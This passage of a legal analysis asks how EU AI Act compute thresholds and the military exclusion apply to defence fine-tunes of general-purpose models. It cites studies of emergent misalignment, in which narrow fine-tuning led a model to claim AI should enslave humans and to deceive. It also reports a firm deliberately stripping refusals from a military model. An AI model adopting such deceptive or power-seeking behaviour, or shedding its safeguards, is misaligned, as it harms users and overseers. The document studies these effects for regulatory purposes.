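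Heavy filtering of synthetic data can push a modification over the one-third threshold. Suppose a contractor trains the 400-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, which alone uses 20% of the original compute. If the base model wrote 1 trillion of those tokens as invented military scenarios, and the contractor kept one in ten of the tokens it generated, the model had to generate 10 trillion. At about two operations per parameter for each token, that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.52 × 10^25 FLOP, or 42% of the original compute.

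Compute spent on generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not need to be counted, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public material. This treats defence work less favourably than civilian work. A civilian firm can use or publish an open synthetic dataset, but a contractor can hardly publish scenarios based on classified plans, so it must count the compute used to generate them. The original developer may also have used private synthetic data, which would raise its cumulative compute above 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and therefore raise the one-third threshold, but an outsider would find it hard to establish whether it did.

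The Commission also lets providers leave out several other kinds of compute:

- evaluations and adversarial tests that do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers
- the repetition of calculations to save memory

A contractor that uses the hardware-based approach can subtract the chip time it spent on this work.

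### Merging and distillation

Merging the parameters of two models takes very little compute, but under paragraph 121 the merged model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to train all the parameters that went into it. The same paragraph also covers training that starts from existing parameters, which includes all fine-tuning.

This rule makes sense for the total compute of the finished model but not for the modification alone, because every fine-tune would then include all of the original training and exceed one third. The difficult case is a contractor that merges the base model with a version that another firm has trained on 6 trillion more tokens. The contractor has done almost no training, but its product contains the results of an extra 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission does not explain whether this counts as part of the contractor's modification. Counting it would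 fit the purpose of the rule better, since the product has changed just as much as if the contractor had done the training.

In distillation, by contrast, the developer of the smaller "student" model may leave out the compute used to train the larger "parent". This is convenient for defence contractors, which may need a small model that runs offline on a vehicle or laptop.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites experiments in which the best distilled models matched the performance of ordinary ones with 60% less training compute. It recommends that the EU and the United States consider a saving of up to about tenfold when they apply compute thresholds to models that build on earlier ones. The Commission's guidelines do not include such an adjustment.

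It is also unclear whether a distilled model is a modification of its parent. The Commission's lifecycle rule covers only distillation by the original provider or on its behalf. If the student model starts with newly initialised parameters, the better view is that the contractor has developed its own model. The one-third criterion then does not apply, and the relevant figure is the 10^23 FLOP marker for general-purpose models. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 2 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the marker.

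The exclusion covers the compute used to train the parent, but not the compute used to generate private text for the student. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated all 2 trillion tokens, that would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 17 times as much as training the student. If the contractor kept only one token in ten, generation would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On a literal count, the small student would then exceed the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, even though its own training fell short of the marker for general-purpose models. The Commission probably did not intend this result.

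### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring process grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. A contractor might use it in a simulator to train a model to plan supply routes. The European Commission's April draft named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of training. The final guidelines omit the example, but the compute that updates the parameters plainly counts under both rules.

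The attempts are harder to classify. Under the cumulative rule, they resemble private synthetic data, so the contractor should count all of them, including failed attempts it discards. Under the narrower rule for models without systemic risk, the contractor could argue that generating an attempt only prepares for an update. The counterargument is that the algorithm cannot make the update without the attempt. The guidelines do not settle this. They also do not mention the compute used to run a simulator or to apply, rather than train, a reward model.

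The number of training tokens is a poor proxy for compute here. Each token that a dense model generates and then learns from takes about eight operations per parameter, two for generation and six for training, and generating attempts that are then discarded adds to the total. If the contractor generated 10 trillion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter model and trained it on 1 trillion of them, the work would take 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 29% of the original compute, although the model would have learned from only a fifteenth as many tokens as in its original training.

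Commercial developers already make modifications far above the one-third threshold. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Cursor's own training therefore used about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the threshold. Moonshot described that training as continued pre-training and reinforcement learning with high compute, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

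For Composer 2.5, which has the same base, Cursor's share rose to 85% of the total compute, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). That is more than five times the compute used for the original model. A defence contractor that trained a model on this scale would exceed the one-third threshold even if its compute estimate were far off. When the European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, it thought few modifications might meet the criterion but expected the number to grow.

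Sun and colleagues describe a proposal by Hacker and Holweg (2025) that would judge a modification by its method rather than its compute. It would treat reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as a substantial modification, along with jailbreaking and fine-tuning that makes substantial adjustments. A contractor could then make a substantial modification with a short reinforcement learning run that used a tiny fraction of the original compute.

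### Adapters

Many firms fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works alongside the original ones. The original parameters stay fixed, so a contractor can store and deliver just the adapter, which is a comparatively small file. The guidelines do not mention adapters.

Training an adapter takes roughly two thirds as much compute as full fine-tuning on the same text, even if the adapter has only 0.1% of the model's parameters. Each token still has to pass through the whole model, and the backward pass still has to carry the error signal back through it. Adapter training skips only the step of working out changes to the fixed parameters, which reduces the compute from about six operations per parameter to about four.

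If the contractor in Case 1 used an adapter, training would take about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Putting only the adapter's 400 million parameters into the formula would give 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, but this would leave out most of the computation that produced the updates. The higher figure fits the European Commission's definition better because it includes the passes through the full model, which directly contribute to updating the adapter. Both figures are far below one third of the original model's training compute. A contractor would need to train an adapter for this model on about 7.5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

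Some contractors save memory by storing the fixed parameters at lower precision while they train the adapter. This does not reduce the measured compute, because the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

### Successive modifications

Defence software often passes through several firms. Suppose one contractor trains the base model on 4 trillion tokens to improve how it handles military language, then sells the result. A second contractor trains that version on another 4 trillion tokens of material for intelligence analysis. Each has used 27% as much compute as the base model's original training, but together they have used 53%.

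The guidelines do not explain how to treat such a chain. Paragraph 63 compares "the modification" with "the original model", and the singular suggests that each firm counts only its own work. On that reading neither contractor is a provider, even though their modifications together used more than half as much compute as the original training. The reasoning in paragraph 65 supports counting the modifications together. If the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effect of one modification above a third, it can hardly foresee the combined effect of two that add up to more than half.

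Adding the contributions together would solve that problem, but the second contractor would then become a provider partly because of work it did not do and may know little about. The wording favours separate counting, and a contractor can reasonably rely on that reading for now. The AI Office could still find the second modification significant under paragraph 62, for example if it gave the model a capability that neither earlier version had.

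Pistillo and Villalobos addressed chains of modifications in a proposal for the United States. They suggested counting fine-tuning towards the American reporting threshold, then 10^26 operations, once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, in one run or in aggregate. They derived the figure from published scaling data, in which about 14.4% more training compute reduced a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement they considered statistically reliable. For the base model in the four cases, 15% would be 2.25 trillion tokens. Their proposal had a different purpose from the one-third criterion, but it shows that a rule can cover several small modifications without catching ordinary fine-tuning, which they put at typically less than 1% of pre-training cost.

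A single contractor that splits its own training into several runs has a weaker case for counting each run separately. If it trains the model on 2 trillion tokens a year for three years, it will have done the same amount of training as the contractor in Case 2. The guidelines do not expressly require it to add the runs together, but counting them separately would make the criterion easy to avoid. A contractor should therefore keep a running total of its training compute from the first modification.

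The choice of "original model" also affects firms that modify the model later. In Case 2, the contractor becomes the provider of a new model with a cumulative compute of 5.04 × 10^25 FLOP. If a third firm modifies that model, the most natural comparison is with the new total, which raises the one-third threshold to 1.68 × 10^25 FLOP, or 7 trillion tokens. If the contractor's modification had used less than a third of the original compute, there would be no new model in the Commission's sense, and the third firm's compute should arguably still be compared with the developer's original 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

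Another gap concerns base models just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a contractor adds 2 × 10^24. The addition is only 22% of the original compute, but it brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the European Commission's April draft, a modifier that knew or should have known the original model's training compute would have had the systemic-risk duties once the total exceeded the threshold, because nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk.

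The final guidelines do not repeat that rule in their section on modifiers. Under the one-third criterion alone, the contractor is not a provider, and the original developer's model remains below the threshold. The AI Office could still argue under paragraph 62 that the contractor had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. The Act partly supports that argument, since Article 51(2) bases its presumption on cumulative compute and makes no exception for training shared by two firms.

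## Whether compute shows how much a military fine-tune has changed a model

The test in paragraph 62 is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indicator of that. The contractor in Case 1 used 0.013% of the original compute. It is safe on any reading of the guidelines if small military fine-tunes hardly alter a model, but if they can alter it a great deal, its position depends on how much weight the AI Office gives to the word "indicative".

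### The Commission's case for a compute test

The European Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check, because many firms have to work out whether they are providers. Compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that a developer can usually estimate. The Commission concedes in paragraph 16 that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable basis at present. It is still looking for other criteria that smaller firms could apply easily, and in a footnote it mentions benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as a possible future way to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

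A contractor reaches a relative threshold when the amount of fine-tuning data equals a fixed share of the model's original training data. The threshold therefore treats models of different sizes equally and gives contractors no regulatory reason to avoid smaller ones. This argument works only if equal shares of data change models by roughly equal amounts, whatever the data contain.

In paragraph 67, the Commission describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking. It expected almost all fine-tuning at the time to fall outside the rule.

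The Commission's view is that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third compute threshold will change systemic risk. Below that threshold, the modifier normally has no duties, so only the original provider is left to consider the modification. The Commission therefore seems to assume, without saying so, that the effects of smaller modifications are easier to foresee.

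Adapting a model for military use is not in itself a significant change, because paragraph 62 does not include changes of purpose. The Blue Guide passage on which the Commission relies does include them. It covers changes to a product's "original performance, purpose or type", and a defence derivative plainly has a new purpose. Leaving purpose out of paragraph 62 makes sense, however, for models that have no single intended purpose.

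### Measuring behaviour instead

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned an external study of the alternative to using compute, which is to compare how the model behaves before and after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) describes one approach that measures the difference in behaviour directly and another that predicts it from facts about the modification. The views in the study are the researchers', not the Commission's.

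For direct measurement, they prefer capability profiles. An assessor tests both models on tasks of graded difficulty, gives each a level in four broad cognitive domains, and adds up the absolute differences:

d = |O₁ − A₁| + |O₂ − A₂| + |O₃ − A₃| + |O₄ − A₄|

O is the original model's level in each domain, and A is the altered model's. If one contractor raises a single level by 0.3 and a second raises it by another 0.4, the total distance is 0.7. Adding distances this way would help with successive modifications, which the guidelines do not address. Taking only the largest of the four differences would pick out one large change, but the results for successive modifications would not add up in the same way.

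The other direct measure compares the two models' answers question by question. It is called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show. A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. The score depends heavily on the questions, so an assessor can measure agreement on one subject, such as military planning, by choosing questions about it.

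Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. By that measure, a model that has only improved at a few tasks is not a new model.

Their second approach relies on proxies such as the modification's cost, its compute, or the amount and variety of its data, either in absolute terms or relative to the original model. The one-third criterion is a relative proxy. The researchers would want experiments before relying on any proxy. A regulator would apply one modification method at different strengths to several models, measure how much their capability profiles changed, and set a threshold only if the proxy predicted the change well. It would have to test each common method separately, since some need far less compute than others for a similar result. The direction of the change also matters, because removing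 skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them.

The Commission reports no experiments of this kind in its reasons for the one-third criterion, and Pacchiardi and colleagues did not run any. They set no threshold for either approach because they regard setting one as a policy choice, and they leave changes in a model's tendencies, as opposed to its abilities, to later work.

### What military fine-tunes have changed

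EdgeRunner AI, an American company, fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b so that soldiers could use it on a laptop without a network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used language models to turn military documents and websites into 1.6 million question-and-answer records, then trained gpt-oss-20b on the whole set ten times.

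The company packed its records into sequences of 4,096 tokens. If every record had filled a whole sequence, ten passes through them would have come to about 66 billion tokens. The model activates about 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token, according to the deployment analysis *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), so the fine-tuning took at most 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100 chip-hours for the original training of the larger model and slightly more than a tenth as many, or roughly 210,000, for the smaller one. At 40% utilisation, 210,000 chip-hours is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning therefore used less than 0.5% of the original compute. The share would still be below 2% if the original training had run at only 10% utilisation.

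The company tested EdgeRunner 20B on 180 questions about combat arms (mainly infantry), 446 for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. It compared the model with GPT-5, then one of the leading models, at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference, but on the smaller tests that is weak evidence that the models perform equally well. At medium effort, for example, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber questions, with a standard error of 56 percentage points.

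The relevant comparison for paragraph 62 is with the unmodified gpt-oss-20b. FitzGerald and colleagues compared the two models only on six general tests of subjects such as science, mathematics and following instructions. In 18 comparisons, they found one significant loss, in mathematics at low reasoning effort. The fine-tuning thus left the model's generality largely intact, but the published scores do not show how much military ability it added.

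The company's trial runs are more informative about compute. Two runs differed only in whether they made one pass over the data or eight. The eight-pass run used eight times as much compute, but the error rates on the general military test were the same within the margin of error. Three other runs used the same data, a single pass and therefore the same compute. They differed only in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters and does not appear in any formula for training compute. The model trained at the lowest rate made 13% more errors on that test than the finished EdgeRunner 20B, while the one trained at ten times that rate made 128% more.

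*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) gives the before-and-after scores that the EdgeRunner work lacks. The team, which included staff of the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems, adapted an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three stages. They trained it first on 107 million tokens of public American military documents, then on 255,000 questions and answers, and finally on about 19,000 pairs of better and worse answers. At each stage they mixed in general material to preserve the model's other skills.

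The work took about 166 chip-hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Even at the chips' peak speed of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, that is about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or one twenty-fifth of the fallback threshold in paragraph 64 for a base model without systemic risk.

Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on 973 multiple-choice defence questions from 72.0% to 86.0%. A Qwen3 model with nearly four times as many parameters scored 78.1%. The first stage of fine-tuning used about 4 of the 166 chip-hours and produced 6.5 of the 14 points gained. On the five general tests run on both versions, the average score fell only slightly, from 63.95 to 63.44.

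Some of the defence gain probably came from learning to answer questions rather than from learning about defence. The fine-tune started from a raw pre-trained model, and the ordinary chat version of that model scored 77.3% without defence training. Park and colleagues also wrote the test questions in much the same way as the training questions, though from documents they had kept out of training.

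The two direct measures from the Joint Research Centre study would probably give different results for this derivative. The general scores barely moved, which suggests a short distance between the capability profiles, but the answers to the defence questions must have changed considerably. Two unrelated models with accuracies of 72% and 86% on four-option questions would agree about 63% of the time. The two versions can have agreed on at most 86% of the questions, so in the simpler form of CAPA, which counts only each model's chosen answer, the score cannot exceed (0.86 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63), or about 0.62. Whether a regulator sees the derivative as a new model might therefore depend on whether it is interested in broad or military ability.

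### Changes in refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken this safeguard, but it does not always do so. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 general-purpose models and three military ones on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. EdgeRunner 20B, a military fine-tune of gpt-oss-20b, refused 96.7% of the questions, and the unmodified gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0%, so the military training barely changed how often the model refused.

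The company then modified EdgeRunner 20B to refuse less often. The new version answered most of the questions, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%. An assessor who looked only at those scores would have missed the drop in refusals, which was the largest change in the model.

FitzGerald and colleagues regard such refusals as a defect, because soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about weapons and terrorist tactics. That is a reasonable view of a tool for trained users. The test in paragraph 62, however, is whether the change significantly affects systemic risk. For gpt-oss-20b it probably does not, since the model's training compute was about a thirtieth of the level at which the Act presumes such risk. The base model in the four cases is above that level, and removing its safeguards would be much harder to dismiss as insignificant.

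### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves outside the subject it was trained on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on matters unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

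Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how far it varies. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, with one pass over the data and the same settings throughout. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and left out test questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the increase in a behaviour as a share of the room it had to increase:

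shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 20% of its answers before training and 40% afterwards would score 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size.

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control versions on the same prompts, with good answers in place of bad ones. The settings were identical and the compute must have been similar, but the controls hardly changed. The difference came from the content of the answers, which a FLOP count does not measure.

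The experiments do not show that a defence fine-tune will have this effect. Domingues and colleagues chose datasets already known to cause misalignment, and maintenance manuals are a different kind of text. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once and used other language models to grade the answers. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect reduced competence rather than worse behaviour.

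It is also uncertain how the law would classify a stronger tendency to deceive. It would have to count as a change in systemic risk, because it is not a loss of generality and not obviously a new capability. That is easier to argue when the base model is already a systemic-risk model.

Most research on emergent misalignment uses one overall rate of bad answers. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the usual eight-question test, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on that test, even though discrimination had increased. These results count against replacing the compute figure with a single behavioural score.

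### Proposals for a different test

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) predates the Commission's criterion, but its argument applies to that criterion. Modifiers can raise risk, even unintentionally, by improving a model's capabilities or weakening its safety features. The risk is greater when the original model is highly capable or its weights are public, as in the four cases. A rule based on the size of the modification therefore misses changes that use little compute but have serious effects.

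They consider three ways to deal with this:

- Legislators could place duties on modifiers directly, ideally only on those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. A modifier may know too little about the underlying model to assess it properly, however.
- They could require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by limiting the changes they allow. Developers cannot predict every modification and might become too restrictive.
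- They could pass no new rules and instead issue voluntary guidance or clarify how liability law applies. This might not reduce the risks enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone, duties for original developers that cover later modification, and targeted duties for modifiers if a serious risk remains. The size of a modification would then matter less than the risk it creates. But when anyone can download a model, its developer has few ways to limit changes apart from the licence and any safeguards trained into the model.

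Hacker and Holweg propose a more detailed replacement in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They would keep a compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether a modification creates new risks or increases existing ones. They combine it with failure mode and effects analysis, an established engineering method for listing the ways a product can fail and ranking them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice them. The contractor in Case 1 might ask how often its model would misread an abbreviation in an order, what could follow, and whether a staff officer would catch the mistake. If the risks were serious enough, the modification could count as substantial even though it used very little compute.

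Hacker and Holweg also want modifiers to test the base model and the modified one together, so that an investigator can tell which firm introduced a fault. Under their proposal, small firms would have simpler procedures, and a database of models and modifications would record who changed what, although a ministry could hardly list a classified derivative.

The same test would decide who counts as a manufacturer under the revised Product Liability Directive, the EU's law on compensation for damage from defective products. A contractor that became a provider under the proposal would also be liable for defects. The Commission's guidelines have no such effect because they concern only the AI Act and expressly exclude questions of liability.

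### The case for keeping the test simple

The best argument for the one-third criterion is that it exempts many modifiers. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and Williams and colleagues expect their number to grow and warn that regulation can burden smaller firms disproportionately. A behavioural test would require every modifier to evaluate two models before it knew whether it had any duties. Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves expect this to be moderately burdensome unless someone finds reliable proxies.

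Another advantage of compute is that a contractor can estimate it from the training plan and budget for compliance before training starts. It can measure a change in behaviour only afterwards. In a risk review, two contractors with identical derivatives could also honestly reach different conclusions.

In defence, secrecy makes direct measurement even harder. EdgeRunner AI keeps its military test sets private on national security grounds and offers audits only to American service members and civil servants. Park and colleagues rejected several existing defence benchmarks because outsiders could not obtain them, including one open only to eligible government or allied personnel. The AI Office might have to write its own military tests or rely on the contractor's results, whereas it can check a token count without seeing a classified document.

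These are good reasons to use compute to decide which firms normally do not need to worry about the rule, but they do not make compute a good measure of how much a model has changed. In the EdgeRunner and SALUTE experiments, the effects of training depended on the data, the learning rate and the stage of training at least as much as on the number of operations.

### Whether a small modification can still make its author a provider

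The guidelines do not explicitly say whether the AI Office can treat a modifier below the one-third compute threshold as a provider. The contractor in Case 1 has a reasonable argument that it cannot. Paragraph 20, which covers whether a model is general-purpose, expressly allows exceptions above and below its compute threshold. Paragraph 63, which covers modifiers, has no such clause, and the Commission's FAQ refers to modifiers "specifically" above the threshold.

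The text better supports the AI Office's argument. The Commission calls both criteria "indicative", and it would be odd if the figure could be rebutted for only one of them. Paragraph 62 sets out the actual test, which does not mention compute, and paragraph 9 states that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary".

The AI Office would have to justify using this freedom. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. The AI Office would need evidence that the fine-tune had changed the model significantly, and it would probably find it hard to fine a contractor for the period in which the contractor had relied on the published figure.

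Better knowledge of military vocabulary and procedure should not be enough to count as a significant change. The model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned became much better at defence questions while its general abilities stayed about the same, which is the aim of any specialist fine-tune. If that were a significant change, firms that adapt models for medicine or law would become providers too. This would contradict the Commission's position that not every modification should make the modifier a provider, and that few currently do.

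The contractor would be more likely to count as the provider of a systemic-risk model if fine-tuning on its 2 billion tokens removed the base model's safeguards or added a dangerous ability. Either change could significantly alter the systemic risk of a model already in the upper tier, which would make the contractor the provider under paragraph 70. It can reduce that likelihood by running the same tests of refusals and hazardous abilities on the base model and the derivative before delivery, and keeping the results.

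## Whether the military exclusion covers models or only systems

Under the Commission's guidelines, the contractor in Case 2 is the provider of a new model, but it would have no model duties if Article 2(3) excluded that model from the Act. But the article's military exclusion mentions only AI systems, and the rest of the Act treats systems and models separately. The wording therefore favours keeping models in scope, although the Treaties may limit what the AI Office can do about a particular military model.

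No court appears to have decided the point. When the German defence ministry (BMVg) wrote a legal opinion on the exclusion in January 2025, it found no case law on any part of the Act. The ministry's policy on its own use of AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), reprints that opinion as an annex.

### The three parts of Article 2(3)

The current text, which Eduverse reproduces, has three subparagraphs:

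- The first marks the limits of Union competence. The Act does not apply in areas outside Union law, and it may not affect the member states' powers over national security, whoever they entrust with the work.
- The second is the military exclusion itself. It removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" someone supplies them, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The type of organisation is irrelevant, so a private contractor can benefit as much as a ministry.
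- The third concerns systems that nobody has supplied or put into service in the Union. They are outside the Act if people in the Union use their output exclusively for the same purposes.

The third subparagraph limits Article 2(1)(c), which extends the Act to foreign providers and deployers when people use a system's output in the Union. An American contractor might, for example, run a system in Virginia and send only finished intelligence assessments to a European ministry. The BMVg sees the subparagraph as protecting this kind of military and intelligence cooperation, even if the system also serves other purposes, such as law enforcement. The Act has no equivalent rule on the output of models, so the absence of models from the third subparagraph is weak evidence that the exclusion covers only systems.

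*Recital 24*, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, gives the reasons for the exclusion and mentions AI systems but not models. For national security, it relies on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which makes national security the sole responsibility of the member states. For military and defence purposes, it relies on the same article and on the special character of national and common defence policy, which is subject to public international law. International law is therefore meant to be the framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities.

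### When a purpose is exclusively military

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) briefly discuss the exclusion. Like the guidelines on general-purpose models, they are not binding. They do not address whether the exclusion covers models, because the prohibitions they deal with apply only to systems. They are more useful on the word "exclusively", which the Commission reads as referring to a system's purpose or use, not to who operates it. A private operator running a facial recognition system for an intelligence agency can therefore rely on the exclusion, but an army cannot rely on it for everything it does.

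A dual-use system is within the Act. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers remote biometric identification for several purposes, including law enforcement and national security, and must make the system comply. A contractor that sells the same planning tool to a ministry of defence and a civil protection agency would also have to make it comply, although the ministry's own use of the tool for military purposes would remain outside the Act.

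A purely military system can also come within the Act later. If an armed force lends its planning tool to the police, or uses the tool itself for flood relief, the Act applies to that use, even if the use is temporary. Whoever uses the system for the new purpose must first make sure it complies with the Act. The German defence ministry (BMVg) accepts that the country's armed forces pursue a civilian purpose when they help after a natural disaster, so the Act could apply to some of their uses of a tool and not to others.

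When an army buys an ordinary civilian system and uses it for military purposes, with or without changes, the military use is outside the Act, but the seller's duties on the civilian market continue. Germany's defence ministry (BMVg) infers that a use can be "exclusively" military even if a civilian body uses the same system elsewhere, but concedes that this is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the word. The Act's phrase "where and in so far" supports the ministry's reading, since it suggests that an assessor should look at each supply and each use separately.

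In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice defined national security narrowly, as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. Ordinary policing is not national security, and the Commission treats the EU agencies Europol and Frontex as covered by the Act. The BMVg also excludes migration, asylum and border control from national security. An army will rarely need to rely on the national security ground, because Article 2(3) lists military and defence purposes separately, but it may be the only ground available to an intelligence service that buys a derivative.

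The BMVg also requires the military purpose to be fixed and objectively verifiable, so an assertion or a possible future use is not enough. Operations, exercises and measures to maintain readiness all count as military purposes. German project teams must settle and record the purpose as early as possible, normally during the analysis phase of a procurement.

The BMVg took this test from commentary on procurement law, where the Court of Justice has its own test for military goods. In *InsTiimi* (C-615/10, 2012), a research centre of the Finnish armed forces bought a tiltable turntable for electromagnetic measurements without following the normal tendering rules. The Court held that a product with essentially identical civilian uses qualifies for the military exception only if its intrinsic characteristics, and not just the buyer's intention, show that it was specially designed, developed or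 substantially modified for military purposes.

A contractor could use *InsTiimi* to argue that heavy military training makes a general-purpose model a military product. The analogy is limited because the Court was interpreting an exception for arms, in procurement law and the Treaty, that depends on what the product is, whereas Article 2(3) of the AI Act depends on its purpose. An unmodified civilian system in military use would fail the *InsTiimi* test but is outside the Act under recital 24. Special design for military use is therefore good evidence of an exclusively military purpose, but it is neither necessary nor conclusive.

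The drafting history supports that distinction. ECNL (2022), a paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quotes the Commission's original proposal, which excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The final text drops "developed" and refers instead to supply, putting into service and use. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers for the public, still describes the exclusion as covering systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes. A contractor shouldn't rely on that summary, because designing a tool for soldiers will not keep it outside the Act if the contractor also sells it to a police force.

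### The case for keeping models in scope

On the narrow reading, the exclusion covers only AI systems. The argument for this starts from Article 2(1)(a), which brings general-purpose models into the Act's scope in separate wording from AI systems. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a study of AI that developers use only within their own organisations, also analyses the wording on models and systems separately. If models come into scope separately, one would expect an exclusion meant to remove them to name them.

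Other exclusions in Article 2 explicitly mention AI models. Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models" developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development on systems or models before release. Recital 25, which explains the research exclusions, also refers to both, while Recital 24, which explains the military exclusion, refers only to systems.

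ECNL quotes a compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the Council of the EU in which the military and research exclusions both referred only to AI systems. By the time the Act was final, legislators had added models to the research exclusion but not to the military one. This is better evidence than the final provisions alone, because it shows that someone revisited the older wording with models in mind.

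Article 2(12) also suggests that the military exclusion covers only systems. It excludes most AI systems released under a free and open-source licence and, like the military exclusion, does not mention models. If "AI systems" in Article 2 included models, most open-weight models would already be outside the Act and would not need their own, more limited exemption from the model duties.

Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". This contradicts the argument a contractor might make that its derivative is itself an AI system because it infers outputs from inputs, as the definition in Article 3(1) requires.

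The 2026 amendments add a little support for reading the military exclusion as covering only systems. The European Parliament and Council changed Article 2(2) and 2(7) and added Article 2(13), but left the exclusion's wording as it was. The same regulation created Article 4a, which refers to "other AI systems and models" when it allows the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias. But the legislators were mainly concerned with delays and paperwork and may not have thought about military models, so the unchanged wording is weaker evidence than the earlier change to the research exclusion.

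A weakness of the textual argument is that "AI systems" may have been the only term available when the military exclusion was drafted. The Commission proposed the exclusion in 2021, before the draft Act had any rules for general-purpose models. Governments that had agreed on a sensitive provision may then have preferred not to reopen it. The Act is also imprecise elsewhere, for example where Article 2(6) applies "put into service" to models. A court that wanted to read the exclusion broadly could cite both the timing and the imprecise drafting.

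An argument that the exclusion covers models would have to overcome the rule that exceptions to Union law are interpreted strictly. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou relies on this rule in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The German defence ministry (BMVg) also accepts it, although the ministry would gain from a wide exclusion.

### The case for excluding defence models as well

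On the broad reading, the Act does not apply to a model that only armed forces will use, or to the system that contains it. One argument for this reading is that Article 4(2) TEU leaves national security to the member states, and equipping an army is close to the core of national security. The first subparagraph of Article 2(3) of the Act repeats the point about national security without mentioning systems or models.

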